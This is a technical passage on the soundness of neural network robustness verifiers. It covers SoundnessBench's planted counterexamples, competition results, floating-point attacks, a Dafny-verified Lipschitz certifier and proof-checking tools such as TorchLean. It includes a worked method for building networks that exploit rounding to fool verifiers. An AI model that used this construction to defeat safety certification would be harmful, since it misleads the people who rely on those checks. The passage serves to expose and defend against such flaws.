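Two benchmarks are built to avoid this problem. One turns 3-SAT logic formulas into ReLU networks, much like the hardness proofs described at the beginning. Its creator knows which 50 formulas have a solution and which 50 don't, and so knows the correct answer to every case. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 100. SuperSimple, a short program built on an established library, gave 14 incorrect answers.

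The other is SoundnessBench. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, plant counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find.

1. For half of the training examples, choose a random point in the perturbation set and a wrong class for it.
2. Train the network to give the wrong class at that point, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make the point easy to find.
3. At the same time, train it to classify correctly the points that attacks find. These include points from several earlier rounds, because training on new ones alone can undo what the network learned from the old ones.
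4. Discard every planted point that a stronger attack finds or that the network classifies correctly.

The other half of the examples have no planted counterexample, so a tool's developers can't assume every property is false. The full benchmark has 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. If a tool reports a proof for an example with a hidden counterexample, the proof must be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found bugs this way in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. They also note that Marabou's reported 100% success on the transformer benchmark in 2023 later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

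The 2026 competition used a smaller version with two networks and 60 cases.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple's attack found none of the planted points, so they are well hidden from a standard attack, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found most of them. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 properties in that year's version, while NeuralSAT reported 12 of the properties as proved and CORA reported 18. A tool that passes such a test may still have bugs that these networks don't trigger.

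### Rounding errors

A verifier without bugs can still be wrong about the network that people run, because computers round numbers. According to George and colleagues, Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that attackers can exploit this numerical error to refute robustness claims. Complete verifiers are vulnerable too. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a paper by Zombori and colleagues titled *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*.

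A small calculation shows how large the error can become. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have 24 binary digits of precision, so just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 they can represent only even whole numbers. Now compute

D = (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216.

D is 1 in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the sum rounds back to 16,777,216, so D is 0. If the program subtracts before adding the 1, D is 1 again.

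An attacker can build this calculation into a network and add 10·(1 − D) to the score of a wrong class. A verifier that uses exact or 64-bit arithmetic finds that the extra term is always zero. On a device that adds the numbers in the first order with 32-bit precision, the term adds 10 to the wrong class's score on every input.

The usual remedy is outward rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three decimal places, for example, 1/3 becomes the interval [0.333, 0.334]. The final interval is then guaranteed to contain the exact result despite the verifier's rounding errors. PyRAT's developers say it provides this guarantee when it runs on a CPU.

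But the deployed network does not always compute the exact result. In the example, outward rounding with 64-bit numbers gives D the interval [1, 1], which is correct for exact arithmetic but excludes the 0 that the device produces. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its guarantees hold for exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed network. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. They also built networks that change their behaviour depending on the order and precision of the operations, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They argue that practical soundness takes much more computation.

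These networks are malicious. In an ordinary network, rounding usually matters only when the margin is close to zero, but such cases do occur. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples in the 2025 competition that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Someone who trained the network themselves could guard against most of these cases by requiring a margin slightly above zero, but this safeguard is unreliable for a network downloaded from an untrusted source.

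Another approach is to verify the program itself, including its floating-point rounding, instead of an idealised network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general software verifiers, which can do this but do not scale well to large networks.

### A certifier with a formal proof

Bugs in a certifier can also invalidate most of its certificates. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a program by Leino and colleagues that certifies answers using Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's outputs can change. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary MNIST network and doubled those in the next. This left the network's answers unchanged but triggered a bug that made the computed constants far too small. The program then reported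 that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at an ℓ₂ radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples at that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

A second bug made the program certify, at every radius, any answer in which all classes had the same score. A third problem was that rounding turned the constants into zero for networks with very small weights.

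Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools check a proof that the code meets its specification. For each layer, the program computes an upper limit on how much the weight matrix can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so multiplying these limits gives a limit for the whole network. If the top class's score leads the others by more than this limit times the radius, no perturbation within the radius can change the predicted class.

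In the running example, the first layer stretches every vector by √2 and the output weights (1, 1) have length √2, so y changes by at most √2 · √2 = 2 per unit of distance. Since y = 0 at (0, 0), y ≤ 2r on the ℓ₂ ball of radius r around that point, and this bound is exact. In larger networks, the product of the layers' maximum stretch factors is usually too high, because the vectors that one layer stretches most rarely come out in the direction that the next layer stretches most.

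The program computes with exact fractions, so rounding can't corrupt its bounds. But its proof assumes that the network also computes exactly, so some floating-point problems remain. The method covers only fully connected ReLU networks and is not based on linear relaxation. Verifying the code of a tool like α,β-CROWN would be far harder. Tobler and colleagues estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much work as writing it.

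### Proofs that another program can check

A large verifier doesn't have to be free of bugs if it produces a proof that a small, trusted program can check. Branch and bound suits this approach. For the property y < 2.5 in the running example, the proof could consist of the three cases from the earlier neuron splitting, each with its upper bound of 2. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and that each bound is valid. It doesn't rely on the code that chose the splits or tuned the slopes, so bugs in that code can't make it accept a false proof. The difficulty is the size of the proof, because a hard property can require hundreds of thousands of cases, each with its own slopes and multipliers.

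Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, who also develop NeuralSAT, pursue this approach in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's organisers eventually want to require a proof whenever a tool claims that a property holds. This would remove unsupported claims from the results and make it matter less whether people or a coding agent wrote the verifier. Zhou and colleagues point out that, for now, proof-producing verifiers can't check the claims of most other tools.

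TorchLean (George et al.) checks certificates inside the proof assistant Lean. An outside tool, such as a CROWN-based verifier, can supply the bounds, but TorchLean treats them as unproven until Lean has checked them against TorchLean's definition of the network. The same definition can use exact numbers, rounded 32-bit numbers, intervals or linear bounds, so a user can state which kind of arithmetic a proof covers.

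TorchLean can run networks on a GPU, but it treats the GPU's code as an external component that Lean has not verified. As with exported graphs, the network's definition must also match the deployed program, including details such as how the program pads images.
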